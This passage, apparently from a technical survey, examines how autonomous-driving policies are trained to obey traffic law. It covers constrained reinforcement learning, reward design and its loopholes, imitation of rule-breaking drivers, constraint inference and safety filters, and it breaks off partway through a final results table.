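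Every policy's training costs settled below the limit, but about one test in ten still included a violation, as expected, because the limit allows some. The team notes that a limit of zero would represent a strict rule, but training with it did not converge. The stricter setting of the Munich method also had more collisions than the looser one, though the difference of roughly seven crashes in 600 scenarios could be chance.

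### Limits missed on new roads

Girgis and colleagues applied constraints to a much larger driving policy, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans short trajectories. They limited each of three types of failure to 1% and tested the model on difficult recorded scenes, then on synthetic scenes that required it to correct its course.

| Policy and test | At-fault collision | Left the drivable area | Wrong direction |
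|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, real scenes | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% |
| Fixed equal weights, real scenes | 9.2% | 33.9% | 10.0% |
| Constraints of 1%, real scenes | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| Constraints of 1%, synthetic scenes | 14.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |

On real scenes, the constraints reduced all three kinds of failure, while fixed weights made the model worse than before reinforcement learning. But the constrained model still exceeded every limit, and on synthetic scenes it did so by at least a factor of ten. An older Lagrangian algorithm had a lower collision rate on the real scenes, at 1.4%, but a higher off-road rate, at 10.9%.

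The team also found that a high multiplier may have little effect. Their algorithm samples several trajectories for the same scene and rescales their scores by how much those scores vary. When it added the reward and costs before rescaling, the multiplier for leaving the road rose almost to its maximum without reducing the failure rate to the target. Rescaling the reward and each cost separately restored much of the multiplier's influence.

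A policy normally learns how bad a mistake is by making it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted the collisions during training in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*. On a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, a standard algorithm with a small fixed penalty crashed about 556 times in 2,000 training runs, and the Lagrangian version crashed 454 times. In later tests, their collision rates were 24% and 17% respectively, but results varied so much that the Lagrangian version's advantage is uncertain. The team's own method, which predicts risk with a learned model of traffic, crashed 284 times in training and in 5% of tests. All these crashes happened in a simulator, and nobody could train a car this way on public roads.

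A policy can also meet the constraint in simulated traffic but violate it on real roads. Suppose real drivers leave less room than simulated ones, so that cutting in causes a violation 25% of the time instead of 10%. A policy that cuts in on 20% of trips then commits 0.05 violations per trip, two and a half times the limit. The multiplier would have corrected this during training, but it stops changing when training ends.

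Even removing the randomness from a trained policy can make it exceed the limit. If the limit in the cut-in example were 0.06 violations per trip, the best policy would cut in on 60% of trips. Engineers often deploy or test only the policy's most typical action, as Tetteh and Fleming did. Here that action is to cut in, so the car would cut in on every trip and average 0.1 violations per trip.

### Rare disasters

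Suppose a policy kills somebody once in 10,000 trips and the engineer gives a death a cost of 100. The average cost is 0.01 per trip, so the policy passes a limit of 0.02. The engineer can raise the cost of a death, but that affects training only if a death occurs during the training trips. A batch of 1,000 trips contains no death about 90% of the time. The measured cost is then zero and the multiplier falls. When a death does occur, the measured cost jumps to at least 0.1, five times the limit, and the multiplier rises sharply. The measured cost is accurate when averaged over many batches, but a single batch gives the algorithm very poor guidance.

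The situation is worse if the policy learns from a model that has never seen the event. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with two actions. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1, while the safe action has zero reward and zero cost. The cost model predicts zero cost for both, so the policy chooses the unsafe action. The violation shows up in real driving, and the multiplier rises after every round. But the policy never changes, because the penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, which is always zero.

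Several methods try to give rare costs more weight in training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated future costs as a major cause of violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states in a memory and raises the estimated cost of states near them. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models extreme costs separately and replays them more often, and it reports fewer violations than methods that constrain only the average cost. Both methods need at least some examples, so the constraint does not cover a disaster missing from the simulator.

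### Who chooses the number

In research papers, engineers choose the limit $d$. Wang and colleagues list their value of 7.5 in the same table as the batch size and report that they found such settings by trial and error. Choosing $d$ this way is sensible for comparing algorithms, but on the road $d$ would determine how often a car may break the law.

A company could instead derive the number from an official target. The EU's indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour is about $3.3\times10^{-8}$ per 20-minute trip. If one violation in a million led to a death, and nothing else did, the limit would be

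$$d=\frac{3.3\times10^{-8}}{10^{-6}}\approx 0.033$$

or one violation in every 30 trips. If one in 100,000 led to a death, the limit would be one in 300. The calculation is easy to inspect, but the result depends on a ratio that few companies could estimate well for a single rule.

Human driving offers another benchmark, but a limit taken from the German recordings would write those drivers' violations into the specification.

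It is harder to settle who may decide how often a policy can break a rule. A manufacturer cannot exempt itself from the traffic code, and the EU, UN and British texts give no permitted rate for breaking an individual rule. An official might reasonably refuse to provide one, since a published limit of 0.02 for failing to yield would look like permission not to yield. Without an official limit, the policy still breaks the rule at whatever rate training happens to produce, and nobody has to defend that rate in advance.

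A reasonable compromise would be for regulators to set limits on injuries and require manufacturers to disclose the $d$ they used for each rule. An authority could then compare each $d$ with how often the cars break the rule. Manufacturers would probably resist, because a claimant's lawyer could present the number as proof that the company had planned for violations. An engineer who trains with a fixed penalty also accepts some rate of violations, but doesn't have to write it down.

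### Why legal constraints differ from physical ones

Researchers developed most of these methods for physical limits, such as keeping a robot away from a hazard. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, argues that legal limits are harder to express. A drone over a volcano is equally unsafe whether it flew there or the wind blew it there. This difference often matters legally, because the law may prohibit causing a result and not the result itself.

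Ashton, a computer scientist, sorts laws by the information a program would need to apply them. A speed limit depends only on the present state. Careless driving depends on a sequence of actions, whatever their result. Causing death by careless driving also requires that those actions caused a death. Attempted crimes concern harm that never occurred, and some offences depend on what the person intended.

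An ordinary CMDP handles the first of these easily, because its cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ depends only on the current state and action. For the others, the policy needs memory. The German rule that allows three seconds to restore a safe gap, for instance, requires a timer in the state. Ashton accepts that engineers can add such variables but warns that the state becomes unwieldy when there are many rules. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *Brain-SAD* that driving research often uses a fixed function of the state as the cost. A car may then incur the same cost whether a neighbouring car is going straight or about to turn across its path.

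Intent is more difficult because, as Ashton notes, nobody has defined it for a learning algorithm in a way that a court would clearly accept. Lesser faults, such as recklessness and negligence, depend largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, and a constrained policy's cost critic may provide evidence of that against its maker. In the cut-in example, a well-trained critic predicts 0.1 violations whenever the car is about to cut in. A human who foresaw a one-in-ten chance of forcing somebody to brake hard, and went ahead to save time, could well be careless, and having waited on the previous four trips would be no defence.

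This exposes the main mismatch between the mathematics and the law. At a multiplier of 40, the policy scores the same whether it obeys the rule or breaks it, as if the penalty were a fee for breaking it. Some legal penalties do work roughly like fees, and a robotaxi company may treat parking tickets as a cost of doing business. A ban on passing a stopped school bus is different, because the state does not allow violations for any fee and can revoke the permit of a company that acts as if it did.

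In the cut-in example, the multiplier can be treated as only a tool for finding the policy, while the limit carries the legal meaning. With a limit of zero, any multiplier above 40 makes the car wait every time, so the ban holds. This works because waiting is always possible and the reward lost by waiting is known. On a real road, zero may be unattainable because another driver can force the car into a violation or a sensor can misread a sign. Engineers then choose a small positive limit to make training work, and the policy can use that allowance for any violation that increases its reward, including avoidable ones. A separate limit of zero on avoidable violations would reduce this problem, if engineers can define which ones are avoidable. For the remaining failures, the car needs a check on each action as it drives.

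## Teaching rules through rewards and demonstrations

Many driving policies train without an explicit cost limit and learn about the traffic code from the rewards they receive or the drivers they copy. An engineer can therefore teach a rule by scoring the policy's actions against it or by choosing demonstrations from drivers who obey it.

### Scoring actions against the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues used both methods to train their small vision-language-action model. In the first stage, the model learned to copy a rule-based program's throttle and steering, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator.

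The second stage was reinforcement learning, although the car never actually drove. Each update worked on one recorded image:

1. The model proposed an action, and the training program sampled four candidates around it.
2. A separate vision-language model, whose parameters stayed fixed, described the scene as a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the road was wet or a pedestrian was waiting to cross.
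3. A logic program used these facts to work out which rules applied.
4. A simple model of the car's motion predicted the result of each candidate, and the program checked that result against the rules.
5. Training made candidates more likely if they scored above the group's average, and less likely if they scored below it.

The program checked three parts of the UK Highway Code. For Rule 125, the car's speed must not exceed the lowest of four thresholds, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. For Rule 126, the gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, so fog on a wet road requires no more room than the worse of the two conditions alone. The third check, from the Code's hierarchy of road users, requires the car to begin slowing, but not to stop, when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority,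 for example at a zebra crossing.

Each rule $r$ that applies gets a score $s_r$ of 1 if the candidate satisfies it and −1 if not. With $n$ applicable rules, of which the candidate satisfies $n_{\text{pass}}$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_r s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$$

The last term is the squared difference between the candidate action $a$ and the demonstrator's action $a^*$.

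### How averaging trades one rule for another

Suppose all three rules apply, and the car keeps a safe speed and distance but does not slow for a pedestrian. The rule part of the reward is

$$\frac{1+1-1}{3} + 0.05\times\frac{2}{3} = 0.37$$

The car would also get a reward of 0.37 if it slowed for the pedestrian but followed the vehicle ahead slightly too closely. If it slowed for the pedestrian and broke both of the other rules, its reward would be −0.32. The car therefore gets a higher reward for ignoring the pedestrian whenever slowing would mean breaking both of the other rules. A strict priority order could prevent this.

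With only these three rules, such a choice rarely arises, because slowing down usually helps with all of them. But averaging also makes each rule matter less as more rules apply, so pedestrian priority would have the least weight in situations where many apply, such as a busy junction in the rain. Correcting one violation adds $2.05/n$ to the reward, which is 2.05 if pedestrian priority is the only applicable rule, 0.68 if there are three and 0.10 if there are twenty.

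The penalty for departing from the demonstration does not shrink in the same way. Suppose the demonstrator drove past the pedestrian at 90% throttle, and the car must release the throttle completely to comply. Complying then incurs a penalty of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which is more than the 0.68 it gains when three rules apply, so the highest-scoring action is to copy the demonstrator and drive on.

### A higher pass rate on recorded images

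Dagda and colleagues tried three reinforcement learning algorithms, and the best raised the overall rule pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. Before reinforcement learning, despite its 92.9% pass rate, the model did not slow in any test image where a pedestrian or cyclist had priority. Afterwards, it slowed in all of them. On icy roads, the share of images with a safe speed rose from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance improved much less, and the model still failed that check in about 10% of the images where it applied.

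The demonstrations probably caused some of the early failures. The demonstrator's program reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead but may have ignored a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, in which case a model that copied it would do the same.

The team then retrained the model several times, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time. The table shows how often each version broke each rule.

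| Rules in the reward | Pedestrian priority | Safe speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without pedestrian priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. The first column only partly supports this, because violations of pedestrian priority rose almost as much when the team removed the speed rule as when it removed the priority rule. The speed and distance rules may have reduced these violations by teaching the model to slow down more generally.

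The 5.9% for following distance is lower than the 10% implied by the paper's other results, perhaps because the table counts all test images, even those where the rule did not apply. If so, the 6.1% for pedestrian priority could mean that the car failed to slow for most of the people who had priority.

No version was trained on the imitation penalty alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rules. Reinforcement learning also reduced the average steering error from 18.7% to 5.4%, although the first stage had already trained the model to minimise that kind of error. Some of the gain may have come from more training.

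A more basic limit is that the model was tested on about 3,600 recorded images. It predicted five steps ahead for each scenario but never had to continue from the results of its actions, for instance by moving off again after stopping for a pedestrian. It also earned no reward for completing a trip. When driving straight, the best version braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two algorithms.

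The checks used in the test also relied on the fixed vision-language model. If that model failed to detect a pedestrian, the priority rule did not apply and driving on did not count as a violation, so the finding of zero violations covers only the pedestrians it detected. Dagda and colleagues acknowledge that performance on real roads is still an open question, and they plan tests in which the model controls a simulated car.

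### Penalising crashes by blame

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROAD*, changed only the collision penalty. A policy normally loses the same number of points for every crash, whoever caused it. Such a penalty is hard to set because the car may become either too timid or too willing to crash (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *GIFT Associate Professor Songan Zhang's Team Publishes Paper*, 2026).

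Researchers used a language model to convert Chinese traffic regulations into a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The graph contains 93 driving scenes, the rule for assigning responsibility in each, and the facts needed to apply that rule. For a left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, it contains the duty to give way and lists each vehicle's direction and speed as facts to establish.

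To label a simulated crash, a vision-language model identified the scene from an image, retrieved the relevant rule and answered questions about the facts. A language model then determined how responsible the car was. A smaller image classifier, trained on thousands of these labels, required little enough computation to use during reinforcement learning. The policy lost 20 points for primary responsibility, 10 for shared responsibility and none for secondary responsibility.

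Chen and colleagues trained policies with this penalty and with a fixed penalty of 20 points, five times each at simulated intersections and roundabouts. The last two rows below show the policies' crash rates multiplied by the share of crashes in each category.

| Share of trips | Intersection, fixed | Intersection, ROAD | Roundabout, fixed | ROAD, roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 65.0% | 73.2% | 42.8% | 54.0% |
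| Crashed | 35.0% | 26.8% | 56.8% | 45.6% |
| Crashed with primary responsibility | 20.0% | 11.7% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Crashed with secondary responsibility | 12.0% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% |

Crashes fell overall, and those for which the car was mainly responsible fell most. But crashes for which it was secondarily responsible, which carried no penalty, became slightly more common in both settings. These increases are small and could be due to chance, but the reward would lead us to expect them.

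A policy that crashes still loses the 40 points it would have earned for arriving. Suppose that driving on at a junction gains 1 point compared with waiting. With the fixed penalty, the policy loses 60 points in a crash, so driving on has the higher expected score if the chance of a crash is below 1.7%. If the other driver would be mainly responsible, ROAD reduces the loss to 40 points, which raises the threshold to 2.5%. Chen and colleagues observed that their car crossed junctions "more decisively" when it had the right of way. They count this as an improvement, but it could increase the risk to people in the other vehicle.

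The labels are also unreliable, with about one in five wrong. The full method matched the correct responsibility category in 79% of intersection crashes and 78% of roundabout crashes, compared with 63% and 69% for GPT-4o without the knowledge graph. The method may need to know speed, which is hard to judge from a still image.

The paper's example of right of way is doubtful too. The paper explains the decisive crossing by saying that vehicles from the right generally have to yield, but China's implementing regulations require drivers at a junction without signs or signals to let traffic from the right go first. Either the explanation is wrong or the policy learned the rule backwards.

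### Rewards that tolerate crashes

Hand-written driving rewards had serious problems well before these attempts to include traffic law. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and found that at least 13 used *reward shaping*, which means rewarding ways of driving, such as staying near the lane centre, as well as results. Reward shaping can speed up learning but also discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

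The researchers then compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards they could test this way, seven gave the car that crashed a higher score.

They also calculated how many crashes each reward would tolerate before staying parked became the better choice. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip and $p$ is the probability of success, the two choices are equally good when

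$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. A trained policy may still crash less often than its reward allows.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Nobody had to choose a tolerable crash rate explicitly, but anyone with the full reward can calculate the rate it implies. A regulator could question that rate even if the manufacturer never set a formal limit.

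Some recent rewards still have the same problem. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) gives 200 points for reaching the goal and deducts 500 for a collision, with many smaller terms for speed, position and direction. If we count only the two large terms and give a parked car zero, the break-even success rate is $p = 500/700$, or about 71%, so a car could crash on about 29% of trips and still score as well as one that stayed parked.

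Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tried to remove the loopholes that come from adding many terms together. They found that Roach, an earlier CARLA policy, sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Its reward gave points for standing still at a red light, so the car could earn more by waiting for the next one. Their replacement rewards only progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

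$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in one step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 if the car obeys a minor rule and below 1 if the car breaks it, so speeding reduces the points for that stretch of road. A serious violation ends the trip, and $T$ deducts one further point if the car collides or runs a red light.

The car can earn at most 100 points for progress, so it cannot collect points forever by waiting. With comparable amounts of experience, a policy trained with the new reward achieved a driving score of 38 on a CARLA benchmark, against 34 with Roach's reward. Thirty times as much experience raised the new policy's score to 64. These policies received data on their surroundings directly from the simulator and did not have to recognise anything with a camera.

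The new reward still fails the parked-car comparison, because a crash halfway scores 49 points and staying parked scores zero. How much a crash reduces the total reward also depends on when it happens. Before discounting, a crash after 10% of the route reduces the total by 91 points, while one at 95% reduces it by only 6. Hitting a child near the end of the trip therefore reduces the reward less than hitting a parked car near the start.

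### Copying drivers who break the rules

Learning from human drivers avoids many of these calculations but also copies the drivers' violations. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk said while demonstrating version 12 of the company's FSD driving software that no line of code made the car stop at a stop sign, and that it had learned from videos of human driving. Notebookcheck reports that Musk said barely 5% of drivers come to a complete stop, and that a colleague corrected this to 0.5%.

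Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about its supervised driving system, describes the network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans" and says that an understanding of traffic rules emerges from this learning. That is plausible for rules that good drivers usually follow, but the network must learn to stop fully at stop signs from either unusual demonstrations or some other source.

Speeding is easier to measure. *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that in free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30-mph roads and 44% did so on motorways.

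A model that minimises squared error learns the average of the drivers' actions in similar situations, which can add violations that most of the drivers did not commit. If nine drivers stop completely and the tenth rolls through at 5 mph, the best prediction is 0.5 mph, so the policy may never quite stop. A model that predicts a range of possible actions can avoid this, but if it copies the drivers faithfully, it will roll through one time in ten.

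### What Principle 10 would require

Under Principle 10 of the draft British safety principles in *Automated vehicles*, human driving data should be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The data should also represent comparable places and circumstances.

This wording applies when someone uses human data or a comparison with human drivers to judge whether a vehicle is safe. It is less clear whether it also covers training recordings, although the principle as a whole concerns the vehicle's design. A manufacturer could argue that its training data are its own business as long as the finished vehicle drives lawfully. But a regulator that needs to understand why a car keeps rolling through stop signs will have to look at the demonstrations.

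Filtering out violations requires a program that can recognise them, so the manufacturer needs formal traffic rules even if the policy learns only by imitation. The manufacturer also has to decide how much of a recording to remove. Suppose each minute of driving has a 95% chance of containing no violation, independently of the others. Removing only the minutes with violations discards 5% of the data, but removing every 20-minute trip with a violation discards 64%, because only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of those trips have none. Removing single minutes keeps more data but may leave in the careless driving that led to a violation.

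Impairment and distraction are harder to detect. A drone recording does not show whether a driver is drunk or looking at a phone, and a distracted driver may hold a steady speed until they need to react. A camera inside the car could help, but drivers may not want the manufacturer to keep the footage. Removing every trip with a swerve would exclude some impaired drivers, but also sober ones who swerved to avoid a child.

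Filtering may also conflict with the requirement for comparable circumstances. Esterle and colleagues found that drivers often cut in too closely where traffic merges. If a manufacturer removes those examples, the remaining merges may be mostly in light traffic, and the policy will have little guidance on how to merge lawfully when the road is full. The manufacturer would need to collect more lawful examples from busy roads, or keep the recorded scenes and replace the drivers' actions with lawful ones. With the second option, an engineer is again writing the rule, but through the data.

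### Inferring rules from what drivers avoid

*Constraint inference* tries to recover the rules behind human driving without writing them down. Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, start with a known reward, such as making smooth progress, and assume that the recorded drivers maximised it within some unknown constraints. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It plans the best trajectory under the constraints it has learned so far.
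2. It compares that trajectory with what people did in the recordings.
3. It labels planned actions that look very unlike human driving as forbidden, and recorded actions as allowed.
4. It trains a neural network to tell the two apart, then plans again.

For example, the planner might at first drive 2 metres behind another car at high speed because nothing prevents it. Since the recorded drivers rarely did this, the network learns a constraint against it. Using recordings from an American motorway, Rezaee and Yadmellat reduced collisions and departures from the road to below 1%. Nobody had to specify a following distance, which is useful when the right distance varies with the situation.

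Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, give each change of state a cost $\phi$ and model the probability that a human driver would make it as

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) \propto e^{-\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})}$$

Common movements get a low cost and unusual ones a high cost. The planner must keep $\phi$ at or below 0.05. The team learned this cost from drone recordings at German junctions and reported no violations on more than 1,000 test trajectories from roundabouts and motorways.

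That zero means only that the planned movements stayed within the learned range of normal driving. In the same tests, the planner failed its speed check at 3.3% of steps on roundabouts and 3.6% on motorways, and its collision and distance check at 4.7% of steps on roundabouts and 4.6% on motorways. The engineers had set the limits for these checks by hand, with a maximum speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and a minimum gap of 10 metres, which the car covers in 0.7 seconds at that speed.

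The learned constraint did not distinguish well between good and bad planners either. On one set of junction recordings, a simple search method failed the combined check on speed and motion at 32% of steps but never violated the learned constraint. Geng and colleagues' planner failed the combined check at 5.8% of steps and violated the learned constraint at 0.08%.

The deeper problem is that these methods derive the rules from the recorded drivers' behaviour. Rezaee and Yadmellat's method labels the demonstrations "allowed", so a common violation becomes permitted behaviour. Suppose 57% of drivers on a 30-mph road keep to the limit, 33% drive at up to 35 mph, 9% at up to 40 and 1% faster still. If the program forbids the fastest 1%, it infers a limit of 40 mph, and if it forbids the fastest 10%, it infers 35. It infers the legal limit only if someone sets it to forbid the fastest 43%, and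 choosing that figure requires already knowing the limit.

The law can also require rare behaviour. If Tesla's figure for stop signs is roughly right, a program that learns from ordinary drivers may classify a complete stop as abnormal. It may also classify emergency braking as abnormal, since careful drivers seldom need it, though they must be able to do it.

Inferred constraints are still useful where the law gives no number and local habits help people predict one another, as when pulling away from a junction. They may help a car behave predictably, as Britain's fifth draft principle requires. But engineers need to state the legal limits separately and give them priority over the inferred constraints. Otherwise the planner may reject a full stop at a stop sign because the drivers it learned from hardly ever made one.

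## Safety filters that check the policy on the road

Even the best policies in the experiments so far broke a rule in some tests. A safety filter can prevent some of these failures by predicting where each proposed action would lead and replacing any action predicted to break a constraint.

### One control cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary queue 25 metres ahead, and the filter runs every half second. (Real filters run more often.) The filter assumes that the car can always brake at 6 m/s². It therefore checks whether the car could still stop in time if it carried out the proposed acceleration $a$ for half a second and then braked:

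$$15\times 0.5+\tfrac12 a\times 0.5^2+\frac{(15+0.5a)^2}{2\times 6}\ \le\ 25$$

The policy proposes to hold its speed, so $a$ is 0. The car would need $7.5+18.75=26.25$ metres, and the proposal fails.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three types of filter, called masking, projection and replacement. *Masking* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 70% to holding speed, 20% to braking at 2 m/s² and 10% to full braking. If holding speed is forbidden, the mask removes it and rescales the other two probabilities to 67% and 33%.

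With *projection*, the policy chooses freely and the filter then finds the permitted action $\hat a$ closest to its choice $a$:

$$\min_{\hat a}\ |\hat a-a| \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ passing the check}$$

Here that means braking at about 0.92 m/s². *Replacement* substitutes any action known to be safe, usually full braking, regardless of how close it is to the original action.

Projection changes the action least, but it leaves the car with exactly the distance it needs to stop, so half a second later the only permitted action is braking at 6 m/s². Designers can avoid this by limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks. The margin $h$ is now $25-18.75=6.25$ metres, and a barrier-function filter requires

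$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

With $\gamma=1$, the car may use up the whole margin at once. With $\gamma=0.55$ it has to brake at 3.1 m/s² straight away, and with $\gamma=0.08$ at 5.6 m/s².

### What the guarantee requires

Masking, projection and replacement all rely on the same proof. If the car starts in a state with at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another such state, the car always has a permitted action and never breaks the constraint. The check in the example works this way because full braking is always available.

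The proof needs a model that covers everything the car and its surroundings might do, and an estimate of the state with a known error bound. If the queue is actually 23 metres away, the braking that just passed the check ends in a collision at about 5 m/s. As with the traffic-rule formulas, an extra margin covers small errors but not a queue that the sensors miss altogether.

The methods differ in how much the car has to compute. Masking needs a large enough set of permitted actions at every step, while replacement needs only one. Projection needs an optimisation problem that always has a solution. For a common version of projection that plans several steps ahead, Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move, as they usually do on a road. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated drone, none of the three methods broke the constraint,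 and replacement earned the most reward on average.

On the road, engineers often settle for a weaker guarantee called *legal safety*, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a failure.

### Switching to a verified controller

The *simplex* design replaces the whole controller. An advanced controller drives as long as the situation passes a decision module's safety check. Otherwise a simpler baseline controller takes over. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, built one from the RSS rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Its decision module checks whether the car keeps the RSS minimum distance, and its baseline controller carries out the RSS proper response. The advanced controller regains control only when the distance exceeds the minimum by a set margin, which helps prevent rapid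 switching between the two.

The proof treats the advanced controller almost entirely as a black box, so it could be a neural network. In the team's example, the only requirement on the controller is that it not skip a lane when changing lanes.

In that example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen point on the hard shoulder, with three other vehicles around it. The design has two baseline controllers, one of which is proved to reach the stopping point without a collision if the other vehicles hold a constant speed. If they don't, the second controller takes over and only avoids collisions, giving up the stopping point. Its proof assumes that vehicles behind keep their own RSS distance. Both proofs also assume that the other vehicles stay between the minimum and maximum legal speeds. Taken literally, this speed assumption excludes a van that brakes to a stop on a motorway, although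 the RSS distance itself allows for such braking.

The team's simulations had no collisions, and the car reached the stopping point whenever the other vehicles held their speed. In one run, another vehicle braked for two seconds while the car was accelerating to merge. The car braked in its lane, then merged behind a vehicle it had planned to pull in front of. The advanced controller was a conventional planner. The simulations varied the other vehicles' braking but did not test a sudden cut-in.

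| Method | Guarantee | Assumption about perception | Assumption about other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy can choose only actions that pass the check | Errors stay within a known bound | They stay within the filter's model |
| Projection | The car carries out the nearest action that passes | Errors stay within a known bound | They stay within the filter's model |
| Simplex with RSS rules | The car keeps the RSS distance to vehicles ahead | Positions and speeds are correct | They keep to legal speeds, and those behind keep their distance |

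### How badly others might drive

The filter's model of other drivers largely determines which actions it permits. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, express this with a number $V$ that measures how far two cars are from a collision. The automated car may take an action $u_A$ if

$$\min_{u_B\in U_B}\ \frac{dV}{dt}\ \ge 0$$

where $U_B$ is the set of actions that the other driver might take. In words, the car must not get closer to a collision even if the other driver does the worst thing in that set. If $U_B$ includes everything the other car can physically do, the filter forbids a lot of ordinary driving, like the worst-case rule that Cosner and colleagues tested.

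Leung and colleagues instead learned the set $U_B$ from recordings of drivers weaving through motorway traffic, assuming that reasonable drivers never put themselves where they cannot avoid a crash. The resulting filter is less restrictive, but its guarantee no longer covers drivers who act outside the learned set. Such drivers cause many of the emergencies a filter is meant to handle.

Assumptions about the car can fail too. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested a learned racing policy in simulation on tracks with sharper corners than it had trained on. It crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with one. They then cut the tyres' grip by over 40% without giving the filter the new value. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with $\gamma=0.55$ and in none with the more cautious $\gamma=0.08$. A cautious setting can therefore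 protect the car even when the proof no longer applies, but this isn't guaranteed.

The two researchers also tested a version of the filter that adjusted $\gamma$ automatically, becoming more cautious when the sensor readings looked unlike the training data. It completed all 60 slippery laps and was slightly faster than the cautious filter, but it could not detect the loss of grip. It became cautious at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those corners happened to be where grip mattered. On a familiar straight road covered in ice, it would probably stay permissive.

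### Violations beyond the planning horizon

Braking can prevent many collisions at the last moment, but it cannot prevent every traffic violation. Suppose a car is overtaking a long lorry when a no-overtaking sign comes into range. If the car plans only two seconds ahead, it may detect the violation too late to return to the right-hand lane.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by combining a conventional motion planner with a learned critic. The critic's reward is mainly the robustness of a traffic rule, meaning the margin by which the car satisfies or breaks it, plus a smaller amount for progress:

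$$V(s)\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t 0.99^t\big(10\,\mathrm{rob}_t+8\,\mathrm{progress}_t\big)\Big]$$

A low value of $V$ warns that the car is likely to break the rule later. Training and driving use the same loop:

1. Every half second, the planner generates a set of two-second trajectories.
2. It discards those that the car cannot physically follow or that would cause a collision.
3. It adds $-V$ to the cost of the remaining ones, so a trajectory costs more if it leads towards a violation.
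4. The car follows the cheapest trajectory. During training, the result also updates the critic.

The planner chooses the actions in place of the usual network, so an engineer can see why it chose one trajectory over another, although the critic's estimate still comes from a neural network.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 100 scenarios from highD, a dataset of German motorway recordings. They trained a separate critic for each of three rules, which cover safe distance, passing faster than traffic to the left, and no-overtaking signs. The recordings contained no such signs, so the team inserted one into each scenario at a random point between 100 and 350 metres along the road. They compared the method with the same planner using the rule's current robustness instead of the critic.

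With a sign at 300 metres, the comparison planner's score began to fall 50 metres before it and the critic's about 70 metres before it, which gives the car an extra 0.8 seconds at 25 m/s. The critic's score also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, as it should, because a car on the left needs more time to move over. But the comparison planner could detect the sign only from 50 metres, while the critic received the distance to it from up to 100 metres away, so some of the gain may come from earlier information. The paper supports its claims with maps of these scores and training curves. It gives no violation rates for either planner, so the experiment shows that the critic anticipates the sign but not how many violations this prevents.

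The critic also adds up margins over time, but whether a trajectory satisfies a rule that must always hold depends on its smallest margin. A large margin early on can therefore offset a small violation later. Because the critic's estimate is only one term in a weighted sum, a trajectory it flags can still score best overall if it is quick and comfortable enough.

### Policies that lean on their filter

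A policy trained without a safety filter has never had its actions overridden. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect of this on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight inside limits slightly too small for that path. They compared training without a filter with training in which the filter corrected every action and the drone lost reward in proportion to the square of the correction's size. The highest possible score was 250.

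| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
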